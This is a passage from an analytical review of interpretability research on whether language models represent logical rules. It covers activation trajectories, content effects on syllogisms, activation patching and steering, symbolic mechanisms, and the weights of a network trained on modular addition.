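The sentence forms that texts with the same logic share could produce the velocity results even in a model that ignores logic. Suppose that subtracting successive vectors removes topic and language, and that the rest of each vector depends only on the form of the sentence:

- (1, 0, 0) for a conditional
- (0, 1, 0) for a general statement
- (0, 0, 1) for a plain fact

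In every version of the weather argument, steps two to four are a conditional, a general statement and a fact, in that order. The velocities are therefore always (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), and the velocity similarity between versions is 1. If we reorder one version as fact, conditional, general statement, its velocities become (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0), and each has a cosine of −0.5 with the corresponding original velocity. The average similarity over all six possible orders is 0.

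This toy model can't distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones, yet its velocity similarity disappears when the steps are shuffled, as it did in Qwen3 0.6B. Adding a large constant component for each language would also keep position similarity high.

Translation does not remove all the shared text either, because the references to "[1]" and "[5]" in step six are identical in English and German.

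The position of a step within the argument seems to be less of a problem. Shuffling changes only which sentence comes at each position, so if the positions themselves produced most of the similarity, it would have survived the shuffle. Position may still have some effect, because Zhou and colleagues used the last layer, and *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* found that the regions for successive reasoning steps become easier to separate in deeper layers.

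A better control would break the logic but keep the order, the sentence forms and nearly all the wording. For example, the first step could say that if thunderclouds develop, then moisture converges over the city. The conclusion at step six would then no longer follow. If the velocities still matched those of the finance version, they would probably reflect wording. A much weaker match from step six onwards would be evidence of sensitivity to logic.

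Other researchers have separated wording from logic in studies of training and of model outputs. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared problems that use only "if ..., then ..." rules with ones that also use other logical operators. As a control, it rewrote the simple rules in the sentence templates of the richer problems, adding words such as "or" and "and" without changing the logic. In one comparison, a model needed 95 training updates for problems with real conjunctions, 3.8 times as many as for the rewritten simple ones. Wording therefore did not account for most of the difference in the number of updates. Similar rewritten problems could also show whether velocity depends on the wording or the logic.

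The opposite approach is to change the wording and keep the logical meaning. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, replaced the rules in reasoning problems with logically equivalent ones. For example, "if moisture converges, thunderclouds develop" is equivalent to "either moisture does not converge or thunderclouds develop". They tested GPT-o3, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and Qwen3-Next-80B, all from 2025. When the problems mixed several kinds of replacement, between 21.1% and 37.5% of the answers changed, about 20 percentage points more than when the models answered the original problems twice.

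Greater difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason. Liu and colleagues also compared two sets of rewritten problems with each other, and GPT-o3 went from right to wrong on 12.5% and from wrong to right on 10.8%. If one set were simply harder, most changes should have gone in one direction. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt made little difference, raising accuracy from 67.7% to 70.4% for Gemini and lowering it from 66.9% to 66.1% for Qwen.

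These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who count two arguments as having the same logic only if they go through the same steps of deduction. Inferring B from A and "either not A or B" requires a different rule from modus ponens, so a model could have a general mechanism for one rule and none for the other. Even so, these results make it less plausible that the models respond to logical structure independently of how a text expresses it.

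Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, varied the expression even more. They generated 100 problems about logic circuits, wrote each in 15 formats, and found that both performance and internal activations varied with the format. Such data would be useful for a study of velocity because the circuit and the format can vary independently.

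### The number and length of steps

All 80 versions of a structure have the same number of steps, but two different structures may have 8 and 16. To compare paths of different lengths, a researcher has to leave out some steps or stretch one of the paths, and either could lower the similarity between different structures. Comparing only structures with the same number of steps would avoid this problem.

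Sentence length also tends to correlate with logical structure. In the English weather version, the third step has 15 words and the fourth has seven. The finance version drops from 17 words to six at the same point. An average over fewer tokens depends more on each word, so short sentences may well produce larger jumps between vectors.

Curvature depends on the size of the jumps as well as the angle of the turn. In the earlier example, two moves of length 1 at right angles gave a curvature of 1.41, and doubling both moves halves it to 0.71. If the pattern of long and short sentences determines where the large jumps come, it can make the curvatures of two arguments rise and fall together. This may partly explain why the curvature similarity for logic, at 0.53, is so much higher than the velocity similarity.

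*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* shows that length can be misleading when models write their own reasoning. It measures the directness of a path, which is the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the distance travelled. If all N moves are equally long and at right angles to one another, directness is 1/√N, so it is 0.5 for 4 moves and 0.25 for 16. Harder problems lead to longer answers, which makes their paths look less direct.

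In competitive programming, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 for models with reasoning training. Corrected for length, it was +0.41, so harder problems had more direct paths than their length would predict. Models without reasoning training had a corrected median of −0.04. The difference between the two kinds of model was much smaller in mathematics and almost absent in Boolean satisfiability problems, which involve determining whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

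This finding shows that correcting for length can reverse the apparent meaning of a path's shape. It does not refute the results of Zhou and colleagues, who did not measure directness.

### Other models and other kinds of content

Zhou and colleagues tested six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Across all six, velocity similarity for logic ranged from 0.15 to 0.19, and curvature similarity from 0.46 to 0.58. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this stability may point to a universal law of how language models represent logic. However, all six models were given the same texts, so shared wording would also produce stable results. Testing an untrained network would help separate the two explanations.

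The stability also raises doubt about whether the measures reflect reasoning ability. Larger models usually reason better than smaller ones of the same family, but these similarities hardly changed with size. Zhou and colleagues do not relate the similarities to answer accuracy, because they study how models read arguments, not how they generate them.

They nevertheless present the results as a challenge to the "stochastic parrot" argument, which holds that language models do not understand language and cannot learn meaning just by predicting the next word. This challenge is premature without better controls for wording, because a system that tracked only the order of sentence forms could produce much the same pattern.

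*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) later applied the same curvature measure to reasoning problems with depths from 6 to 11 and found more variation between architectures. Curvature similarity stayed stable in the encoder BERT but drifted in the decoder-only Qwen. The paper interprets this as a sign that the encoder preserves logic better. That interpretation assumes that curvature measures logic, but the drift could also reflect how the two architectures handle longer texts.

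Subject matter seems to affect curvature as well. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) found that curvature stayed in a narrow range in structured domains but varied widely in open-ended ones, with many sharp turns. This comparison can't separate content from logic either, since open-ended questions probably differ from structured ones in the reasoning they require as well as in topic.

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, varied the content more directly. He wrote 20 sets of short prompts, each with one neutral version and four that added a moderate or strong "concern", which could be positive or negative. The concerns included emotion, morality and identity. For example, "practice your delivery repeatedly" became "practice your delivery desperately". He then measured how sharply each token's path bends as it passes through the layers of a model. (Zhou and colleagues instead follow the path from one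 reasoning step to the next.)

The concerns changed the curvature only slightly. In LLaMA3.2-3b, average curvature was 0.0743 for neutral prompts and 0.0750 for strongly negative ones, an increase of less than 1%. In Gemma3-1b, strongly positive prompts had slightly lower curvature than neutral ones.

Manson also tested whether strong concerns changed the path more than moderate ones. He ran eight tests, one for each combination of two models, two measures, and positive or negative prompts. Only the two for positive prompts in LLaMA were significant, with p-values of 0.006 for curvature and 0.016 for the size of the movements. Multiplying these by eight to correct for the number of tests gives 0.048 and 0.13, so only the curvature result remains below the usual threshold of 0.05.

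It is also unclear whether the concerns caused the changes, because replacing any word will alter the path at least slightly, and Manson acknowledges that he did not test neutral synonyms. The cause may not matter much for interpreting curvature, though, because a prompt's moral weight and a simple change of word are both reasons other than logic for the path to bend. A curve in a model's activations is therefore not a sign of logical inference unless the experiment has ruled out such causes.

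### Distinguishing correct from incorrect answers

If the shape of a path through a model's layers reflects reasoning, it might reveal whether the reasoning is correct. *Truth as a Trajectory* (March 2026) first tested simple measures of the path, such as its speed, acceleration and curvature. Speed did best overall, but no single measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own answers across datasets.

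The researchers then trained a classifier. A language model read each question together with one candidate answer, and they recorded how the vector for every token changed from each layer to the next. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence item by item and keeps a running memory, took these changes and predicted whether the answer was correct. They trained it on one dataset and tested it on eight others that covered science, common sense and reading comprehension. The table gives its average accuracy (in percent) on the datasets it had not seen, with LLaMA 3.1 8B as the language model:

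| Training dataset | Linear probe, one layer | LSTM, original vectors | LSTM, changes between layers | Changes with order ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 73.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 72.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1 | 69.9 | 76.8 | 72.7 |

The LSTM transferred to new datasets better than the probe in all three cases, and also did better than a classifier that ignored the order of the changes. This suggests that the sequence of activations contains information about correctness that a probe on a single layer misses.

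It is less clear whether the changes are more informative than the vectors themselves. The paper argues that changes reduce the influence of particular words and reveal the process of reasoning. But the original vectors worked better after training on ARC-Challenge and about equally well after ARC-Easy. The changes had a clear advantage only with OpenBookQA.

Using the changes in a token's vector doesn't remove the content either, because a network can add them up. If the vector starts at (1, 0) and changes by (2, 1) and then by (−1, 3), the changes sum to (1, 4) and the final vector is (2, 4). A classifier given all the changes can therefore reconstruct everything in the final vector except the starting vector.

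BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has a large influence on the averages. Surprisingly, the LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge got 96.9% on BoolQ, while the LSTM trained on BoolQ itself got only 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the ARC-Challenge classifier's lead over the linear probe shrinks from 8.8 percentage points to 4.2.

Other work also finds that the link between paths and correctness depends on the material. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports that a reasoning model's activations changed more before correct answers than before incorrect ones. The difference was larger in subjects that require a lot of reasoning than in those that mostly require knowledge, and it was much smaller in a model without reasoning training. This pattern would be expected if the changes were related to reasoning, but it doesn't show which rules, if any, the model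 was applying.

A classifier for correct answers may detect only whether the language model represents an answer as plausible. In questions about science or everyday life, the correct answer is usually also the most believable. Researchers could separate validity from believability by using arguments in which the two conflict. For example, an invalid argument can reach the true conclusion that a scar is an acquired characteristic, while a valid argument from the premise that all birds can fly reaches the false conclusion that penguins can fly. A classifier that detected valid inference would accept the argument about penguins and reject the one about scars.

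## Interventions on content and mechanism during reasoning

To separate validity from believability, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, included syllogisms in which the two conflict, such as these:

- Valid but unbelievable: all canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats.
- Invalid but believable: no dogs are cats, and no canines are cats, so some dogs are canines.

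The first argument is valid if at least one canine exists, which the researchers assume. The second is invalid because its premises don't connect dogs with canines. A model shows a content effect if it rejects the first argument more often than valid arguments with believable conclusions, or accepts the second more often than invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms from 64 patterns of premises and ten sets of related terms, and asked models whether each was valid. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for immediate answers and then for answers after written step-by-step reasoning, known as chain of thought:

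| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

Their measure of the content effect is the average of how much believability helps on valid arguments and how much unbelievability helps on invalid ones. For immediate answers from Qwen2.5-32B, this is ½[(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)], or 34.8 percentage points. Chain of thought reduced the effect to 9.6 points in that model and from 21.3 to 1.4 points in Qwen3-14B.

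The effect was known in people long before anyone found it in language models. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) compared people and language models on three tasks. Content strongly affected both groups on syllogisms and the Wason selection task, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to test a conditional. On a simpler inference task, both groups were highly accurate and content made little difference.

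Accuracy close to 100% leaves little room for a content effect, which complicates comparisons between newer models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and found that 12 did better when logic and intuition agreed. The average difference was 10.8 points, but it varied greatly:

| Model | Logic and intuition agree | Logic and intuition conflict |
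|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 99.6% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have a rule that content doesn't affect, or these syllogisms may be too easy to reveal the effect. *DERELAB* (2026) used a different task and found large biases in some newer models. It measured confirmation bias when models had to revise a belief given conflicting evidence. For reasoning about what holds by default, the confirmation-bias gap was 0.94 in GPT-5.1 but only 0.008 in Qwen3-32B with extended thinking. These results don't contradict the syllogism results, because they concern belief revision rather than validity.

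Extended reasoning does not always help with validity, though. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that chain of thought often showed the same bias as direct answers, even when the prompt told the model to ignore plausibility.

Small content effects are also hard to measure reliably. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a shared test for researchers' systems, divides accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026). If the content effect is in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 with no effect but only 56 with an effect of one point. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found a high content effect in Qwen 3 4B and warns that the score's sensitivity to small effects, together with the small sample, can unduly penalise accurate systems. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026)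 substantially reduced content effects by converting arguments into an explicit abstract structure.

Researchers can't tell from any of these scores why a model rejects the argument about dogs and cats. The model may have no rule for such syllogisms, or it may have one that another part of the network overrides. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to change something inside the network.

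### Activation patching on one syllogism

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another run. Researchers often apply it to attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each transformer block. They usually measure the effect in logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities for the next token.

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, applied patching to syllogisms made of letters. With invented numbers, the procedure goes like this:

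1. Run the model on "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". Record the logit of C minus the logit of B. Suppose it is 2, so the model prefers C.
2. Change the second B to D, which gives "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are". Nothing now connects A to C. Suppose the difference falls to −1, so the model prefers B.
3. Run the changed text again, but replace one head's output at one position with its output from the first run. The later layers then compute their results from the replacement. Suppose the difference rises to 0.5.
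4. Compare the three numbers. The patch restored 1.5 of the 3 points lost, or half, and changed the conclusion from B back to C.

The head must carry information that depends on the repeated B, since that was the only difference between the two texts. Repeating the procedure for other heads and positions shows where this information travels.

Kim and colleagues ran interventions on GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 384 attention heads, using 90 syllogisms with letters as terms (A are B, B are C, so A are C). They found a circuit, a set of components that together perform the task. Early heads make B a more likely prediction because B followed "A are" in the first premise. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice. Head 10 in layer 11 then attends to the second B and lowers B's logit, and later heads carry information about C to the end of the text.

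To test the circuit, researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads with averages, which removes information specific to the input. Performance fell when they replaced the outputs of heads in the circuit. When they instead replaced the outputs of all the other heads, the circuit alone restored the original performance. Both results held when the prompts used numbers instead of letters and "each ... is" instead of "all ... are", so the mechanism works on new symbols and some new wording.

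Content interferes with reasoning when the arguments use ordinary words. The circuit was still necessary, and it was sufficient for arguments with true premises, such as one about men, humans and mortality. It did not restore full performance on arguments with false premises, such as "all pilots are people, all people are blond". Other heads evidently contribute when the content conflicts with what the model learned in training.

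In a further test, the researchers changed only the subject, for example "pilots", which should not affect whether the model prefers "blond" to "people". With letters, the logit difference hardly changed on average. With words, it fell by 0.66, which the paper describes as a 300% change from the baseline. That percentage is large partly because the baseline was only about 0.22, at which the correct answer is 1.25 times as probable as the middle term. The effect varied widely between examples, but it shows that the model's preference depends on a word that is irrelevant to the logic.

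The circuit stops the model from repeating a term, which is more limited than implementing a rule of inference. The answer that counts as wrong, "all A are B", is also valid, because it restates the first premise. The test therefore shows that the model picks a new conclusion over one that repeats a premise, but not that it can distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

The results on other syllogisms also suggest that the model relies on the arrangement of terms. Kim and colleagues tested 15 valid schemes. Accuracy was 67% for the scheme above and between 68% and 84% for three others, all without negation. Accuracy was between 4% and 24% for the four schemes where both premises end in the shared term, such as "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are C". A general rule for combining premises would not depend so much on word order.

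Kim and colleagues call the mechanism internal error correction and contrast it with the systematic application of inference rules. Suppression also appeared in models newer than GPT-2. Llama 3.2 1B had a compatible pattern, and Qwen2.5 applied suppression at a different position. Larger versions of GPT-2 used more complex combinations of heads.

### Steering judgements of validity

Patching replaces an activation, while steering adds a vector to it. Bertolazzi and colleagues obtained a validity vector by subtracting the average activation before "invalid" answers from the average before "valid" answers. They obtained a plausibility vector in the same way, using judgements of whether the conclusions alone were true or false.

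The validity and plausibility vectors had cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.64 in the layers where steering worked best. The validity vector's similarities with vectors for two unrelated distinctions, including harmful versus harmless requests, were between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector in some late layers also changed many validity judgements, so the model's representation of plausibility can affect its answers about validity.

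However, "valid" and "true" are both favourable answers, so the overlap might come from a general direction for "yes" or "correct". The harmfulness comparison would not detect this. A better control would use another judgement with a favourable answer, such as whether a word is spelled correctly. The vectors also worked only in late layers, where they may change the choice of answer after any reasoning is done.

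Across models and prompts, the content effect was larger when the vectors were more similar. But chain of thought reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so similarity cannot fully explain the effect. Chain of thought might help, for instance, by having the model write out the premises in a form that makes their logic easier to use.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by adding the average difference between activations on the validity and plausibility tasks. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced the content effect from 34.8 to 7.2 points but raised overall accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Since overall accuracy is the average over the four groups, we can calculate that accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% where logic and believability conflicted. It fell from about 99% to 86% where they agreed, which offset most of the gain.

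The result for Qwen3-14B looks much better, with accuracy rising from 86.5% to 96.7%. But the paper reports the same accuracy, 96.70%, for that model with chain of thought and no steering. This could be a coincidence or a copying error.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used about 16,000 syllogisms and eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation for incorrect judgements from the average for correct ones, multiplied the difference by a number α, and added it to the model's activations. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best α raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6% and reduced their content-effect score from 44.0 to 6.4.

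The best α in that model was −0.9. If the vector simply pointed towards correct reasoning, subtracting it should have made the model worse. In two other models, negative values of α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and positive values improved it on invalid ones. The vector apparently changes how readily the model answers "valid". This could happen if most errors were invalid arguments that the model called valid. The average for errors would then consist largely of activations that precede "valid", and subtracting that average would give a direction towards "invalid".

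A small example illustrates how changing this tendency can remove a content effect. Suppose a model answers "valid" if its score is above 0. The score is the sum of 1 for a valid argument or −1 for an invalid one, 0.5 for a believable conclusion or −0.5 for an unbelievable one, and a constant 1 that favours "valid". Steering subtracts 1 from every score:

| Argument | Score before | Answer before | Score after | Answer after |
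|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 2.5 | Valid | 1.5 | Valid |
| Valid, unbelievable | 1.5 | Valid | 0.5 | Valid |
| Invalid, believable | 0.5 | Valid | −0.5 | Invalid |
| Invalid, unbelievable | −0.5 | Invalid | −1.5 | Invalid |

All four answers are now correct and the measured content effect is zero. But believability contributes as much to the score as before, and the model handles logic the same way.

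Valentino and colleagues' measure of content effects makes this harder to notice. Half of their score is the difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible arguments, and the other half is the difference between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. If we ignore the signs of the differences, a model that always answers "valid" and a model that answers only by believability both score 50, although content has no influence on the first. The measure used by Bertolazzi and colleagues gives them 0 and 100, respectively.

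Choosing α by the ratio of accuracy to the content-effect score can select a value that makes reasoning worse. For Llama 3.1 8B with examples in the prompt, the selected α lowered accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7%. It was selected because the content-effect score fell by a slightly larger proportion.

Steering by a fixed amount did not help Llama 3.2 3B, so K-CAST varies the amount, α, depending on the argument. It compares the model's activation with stored activations from training arguments labelled valid or invalid. If most of the nearest ones are valid, it steers towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%.

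The steering results are useful evidence that the activations contain information about validity that the model's answers don't fully reflect. But K-CAST in effect supplies a second judgement and pushes the model towards it. The training and test arguments also come from the same list of schemes, so their activations might be similar because they share quantifiers and word order. Testing on schemes absent from training would help show whether the information is more general. So far, the results demonstrate bias correction rather than a rule of inference.

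### Signals that select an operation

Some activations seem to carry a task instead of an answer. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted vectors from prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as the pairs "hot, cold" and "up, down" for finding an opposite. Adding one of these vectors to the activations for another prompt can make the model perform the task there.

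To find the relevant heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then patch in each head's output from the original prompt and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. The function vector combines the outputs of the heads with the largest effects.

Todd and colleagues conclude that these vectors refer to functions rather than contain them. In support of this, adding a function vector in late layers has almost no effect, as one would expect if later components had to carry out the task it selects. The validity vectors of Bertolazzi and colleagues, by contrast, work in late layers but not in early ones, which fits a signal for the final answer better than one for an operation.

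Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how such a signal is computed and used. In their main task, a model had to continue a pattern of arbitrary tokens. After "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the correct continuation of "ks ixe" is "ks", because the examples follow the pattern ABA. If they followed ABB, it would be "ixe". Llama 3.1 70B got 95% of these problems right.

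The patching experiment separates a token's role from its identity. Here is a version with one example:

| Run | Example | To complete | Pattern | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | iac ilege iac | ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| Second | ilege iac iac | ixe ks | ABB | ks |
| First, patched from the second | iac ilege iac | ks ixe | ABB, if the patch carries the role | ixe |

Both examples end in "iac", but "iac" is an A in the first and a B in the second. Both problems have the answer "ks", so if patching an activation from the second run into the first shifts the answer towards "ixe", the patch can't simply have copied an answer. The activation must have carried something like the role or the pattern, which the rest of the network then applied to the new tokens.

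Yang and colleagues found heads that have this effect and proposed a three-stage mechanism. In early layers, heads compare tokens and represent their roles. In middle layers, heads use the roles in the examples to predict the next role. In later layers, heads retrieve the token with that role in the unfinished sequence. Removing the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while removing the same number of low-scoring heads from the same layers did not.

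This is stronger evidence for a rule than the syllogism circuit because the tokens are arbitrary, the patch produces a specific new answer, and the components involved are necessary. The middle-layer heads are also largely the same ones that produce function vectors (the two scores have a correlation of 0.82). Their output therefore seems to act as a signal that selects what later heads retrieve, while the attention heads' weights do the comparing and retrieving.

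The evidence extends to 13 models and two further tasks, letter-string and verbal analogies, though the results for GPT-2 were equivocal. But continuing an ABA pattern is much simpler than judging a syllogism, and a pattern of arbitrary tokens has no believable or unbelievable conclusion, so the experiments don't show whether beliefs would interfere with the mechanism. Yang and colleagues did find that the role representations retained some information about the particular tokens, which they suggest might explain some content effects.

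In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models on the same kind of pattern to see when symbolic mechanisms develop. They calculated an average activation for each role, subtracted one average and added the other, and measured how often the answer changed to the one the other pattern would give, which they call the flip rate.

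With two patterns and a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models generalised to new problems like those in training, but the flip rate was only 5%. It rose to 95% with ten patterns, and to close to 100% with two patterns and a vocabulary of at least 500 tokens. More varied training data thus made models more likely to represent roles in a way the intervention could use. Models with altered attention and networks with no attention had similar flip rates, so this behaviour does not require a standard transformer.

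Other models learned from data in which every token always had the same role. If "iac" is always an A, a network can identify the pattern by detecting "iac" in third place, without comparing tokens. These models were accurate on familiar problems, but their flip rate was near zero. When Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time, the models with 100 tokens failed, which suggests that they had learned associations with particular tokens instead of the rule.

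Models with larger vocabularies handled the reversed roles well, even when every token had a fixed role in training. The low flip rates with fixed roles presumably come from these models, because the flip rate at 100 tokens was already low without fixed roles. If both tests used the same stage of training, these models applied the rule through some mechanism that the intervention missed, and a low flip rate is weak evidence that a rule is absent.

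### Could the intervention create the behaviour?

An intervention can push a network into a state that ordinary inputs never produce. Suppose a unit outputs 0 unless its input exceeds 10, and its input normally lies between 0 and 5. Adding 20 to that input activates the unit and may change the model's answer. But the unit plays no part in how the model usually answers, since removing it would not change those answers.

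Patching reduces this risk because the copied activation comes from a real run, but doesn't eliminate it because the activation may be combined with others that would never normally occur with it. In the syllogism with D, for example, a patched head can signal that B is repeated when the premises contain no second B. The removal experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues are therefore important, because they show that the network needs these heads for ordinary problems. Replacing outputs with averages can also create unusual states, so Yang and colleagues' comparison with low-scoring heads is especially useful.

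Steering gives weaker evidence about how models normally make judgements. Bertolazzi and colleagues added their validity and plausibility vectors at natural strength, but their correction for bias worked better at 1.5 times that strength. They also found that the similarity between the two vectors predicts content effects. This finding does not depend on steering, so it supports the idea that the overlap between the vectors affects normal judgements, but it is a correlation across models and prompts.

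Side effects can also show that an intervention does more than intended. Valentino and colleagues found that steering Gemma 2 9B raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 9% in English and 12% in Chinese. Its accuracy on ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. But Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B had smaller increases in perplexity and gained 4.0 and 2.8 points on ProntoQA.

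A more direct test would remove the plausibility component from a model's activations while it solves ordinary syllogisms. If accuracy then rose where logic and belief conflict and stayed the same where they agree, the component would probably be a source of the bias when the model runs without intervention. Removing a random component of the same size would serve as a control.

### Intermediate content in a global workspace

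A reasoning step needs an operation and something to apply it to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) studies representations that a model can use in intermediate steps without writing them out. The idea of a global workspace comes from neuroscience, where it refers to information available to many processes at once.

The researchers' tool, the Jacobian lens, is designed to find concepts in a model's activations that are ready to be put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures the average causal effect of activations on later outputs across many contexts. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space.

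Anthropic, which did the research, gives the example of "France". Once this concept is active in the J-space, Anthropic's model Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic also reports that J-space patterns causally affect performance on such tasks, although they are smaller in magnitude than other representations.

This is evidence that the model represents intermediate content. The same representation of France can lead to "Paris", "euro" or "Europe", so it can't by itself determine which operation the model performs. The request for a capital or a currency must be represented in another part of the J-space or outside it, and the weights must still compute the answer from both representations.

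In another experiment, the researchers prevented Claude from using the J-space. Claude could still converse normally and recall simple facts, but it lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. This result doesn't show that the operations happen in the J-space either. If a model has to work out that a question is about France before it can name the capital, removing "France" will make the answer wrong even when the mechanism for finding capitals is intact.

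The J-space might also contain labels for operations, such as "capital" or "currency". Researchers could test this by keeping "France" active and replacing only the label "capital" with "currency". If this changed the answer from "Paris" to "euro", and from "Tokyo" to "yen" when the content was Japan, the label would select an operation across different content. The lens might still miss an operation that has no convenient word, such as replacing one argument of a sentence with another.

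## Evidence from the weights themselves

Removing or replacing an activation can show that a network needs a component, but it usually doesn't show what the component calculates. Gradients that separate by rule label don't show this either, since they can separate even in a model that can't apply either rule. The most direct way to show that weights implement a rule is to work out from the weights how the network computes its answer. Researchers have come closest to this with addition in small networks.

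### Modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 from any sum of 113 or more. So 5 + 7 is 12, but 100 + 20 is 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network turns addition into rotation. It works like a dial with 113 marks, on which each unit moves the pointer 14 marks. The number 5 moves the pointer to mark 70, and the number 7 moves it to mark 98. Moving it by both amounts gives 168 marks, which is one full turn plus 55 marks. The sum, 12, also moves the pointer 168 marks, so it ends at the same mark.

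In the network, the embedding of a number a contains the pointer's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is the number of marks per unit, or frequency. The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the coordinates of the two inputs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The output weights compare the result with every possible answer c:

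cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. With a = 5, b = 7 and c = 12, the angle is zero at every frequency. With a = 100, b = 20 and c = 7, the angle is w × 113, which is exactly k turns.

A single frequency can't separate the right answer clearly from all the others. At frequency 14, the answer 20 moves the pointer to mark 54, right next to mark 55. The network therefore adds up the terms for five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, some of the scores for 5 + 7 are:

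| Possible answer | Frequency 14 alone | Sum of five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 13 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

The vectors for 5 and 7 represent the numbers, and the later weights add them. No vector needs to specify addition, because the network performs only that operation. This network is an example of a model that holds a rule in its weights alone.

### How the researchers tested the account

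The trained weights match the formulas closely. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores for the answers consists almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along the ten corresponding directions, the neuron activations follow the sine or cosine of w(a + b), which explains between 93% and 98% of their variation.

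When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose significantly. When they kept only those five, it fell by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 (ln 113) that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give.

These ablations test a formula for what the neurons compute, as well as where the computation happens. In one, the researchers replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Most circuits for language tasks have not passed a test like this, because nobody has a formula to replace their components.

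The network eventually got nearly 100% of the held-out pairs right, which rules out the explanation that it stored the training pairs in a table. Every number in the held-out pairs had very probably occurred in training as part of another pair, so the network generalises to new combinations of familiar symbols but could not add a number whose embedding had never been trained. Because there are only 12,769 pairs, researchers can check them all, which leaves Kripke's sceptic no untested case in which quaddition might differ from addition.

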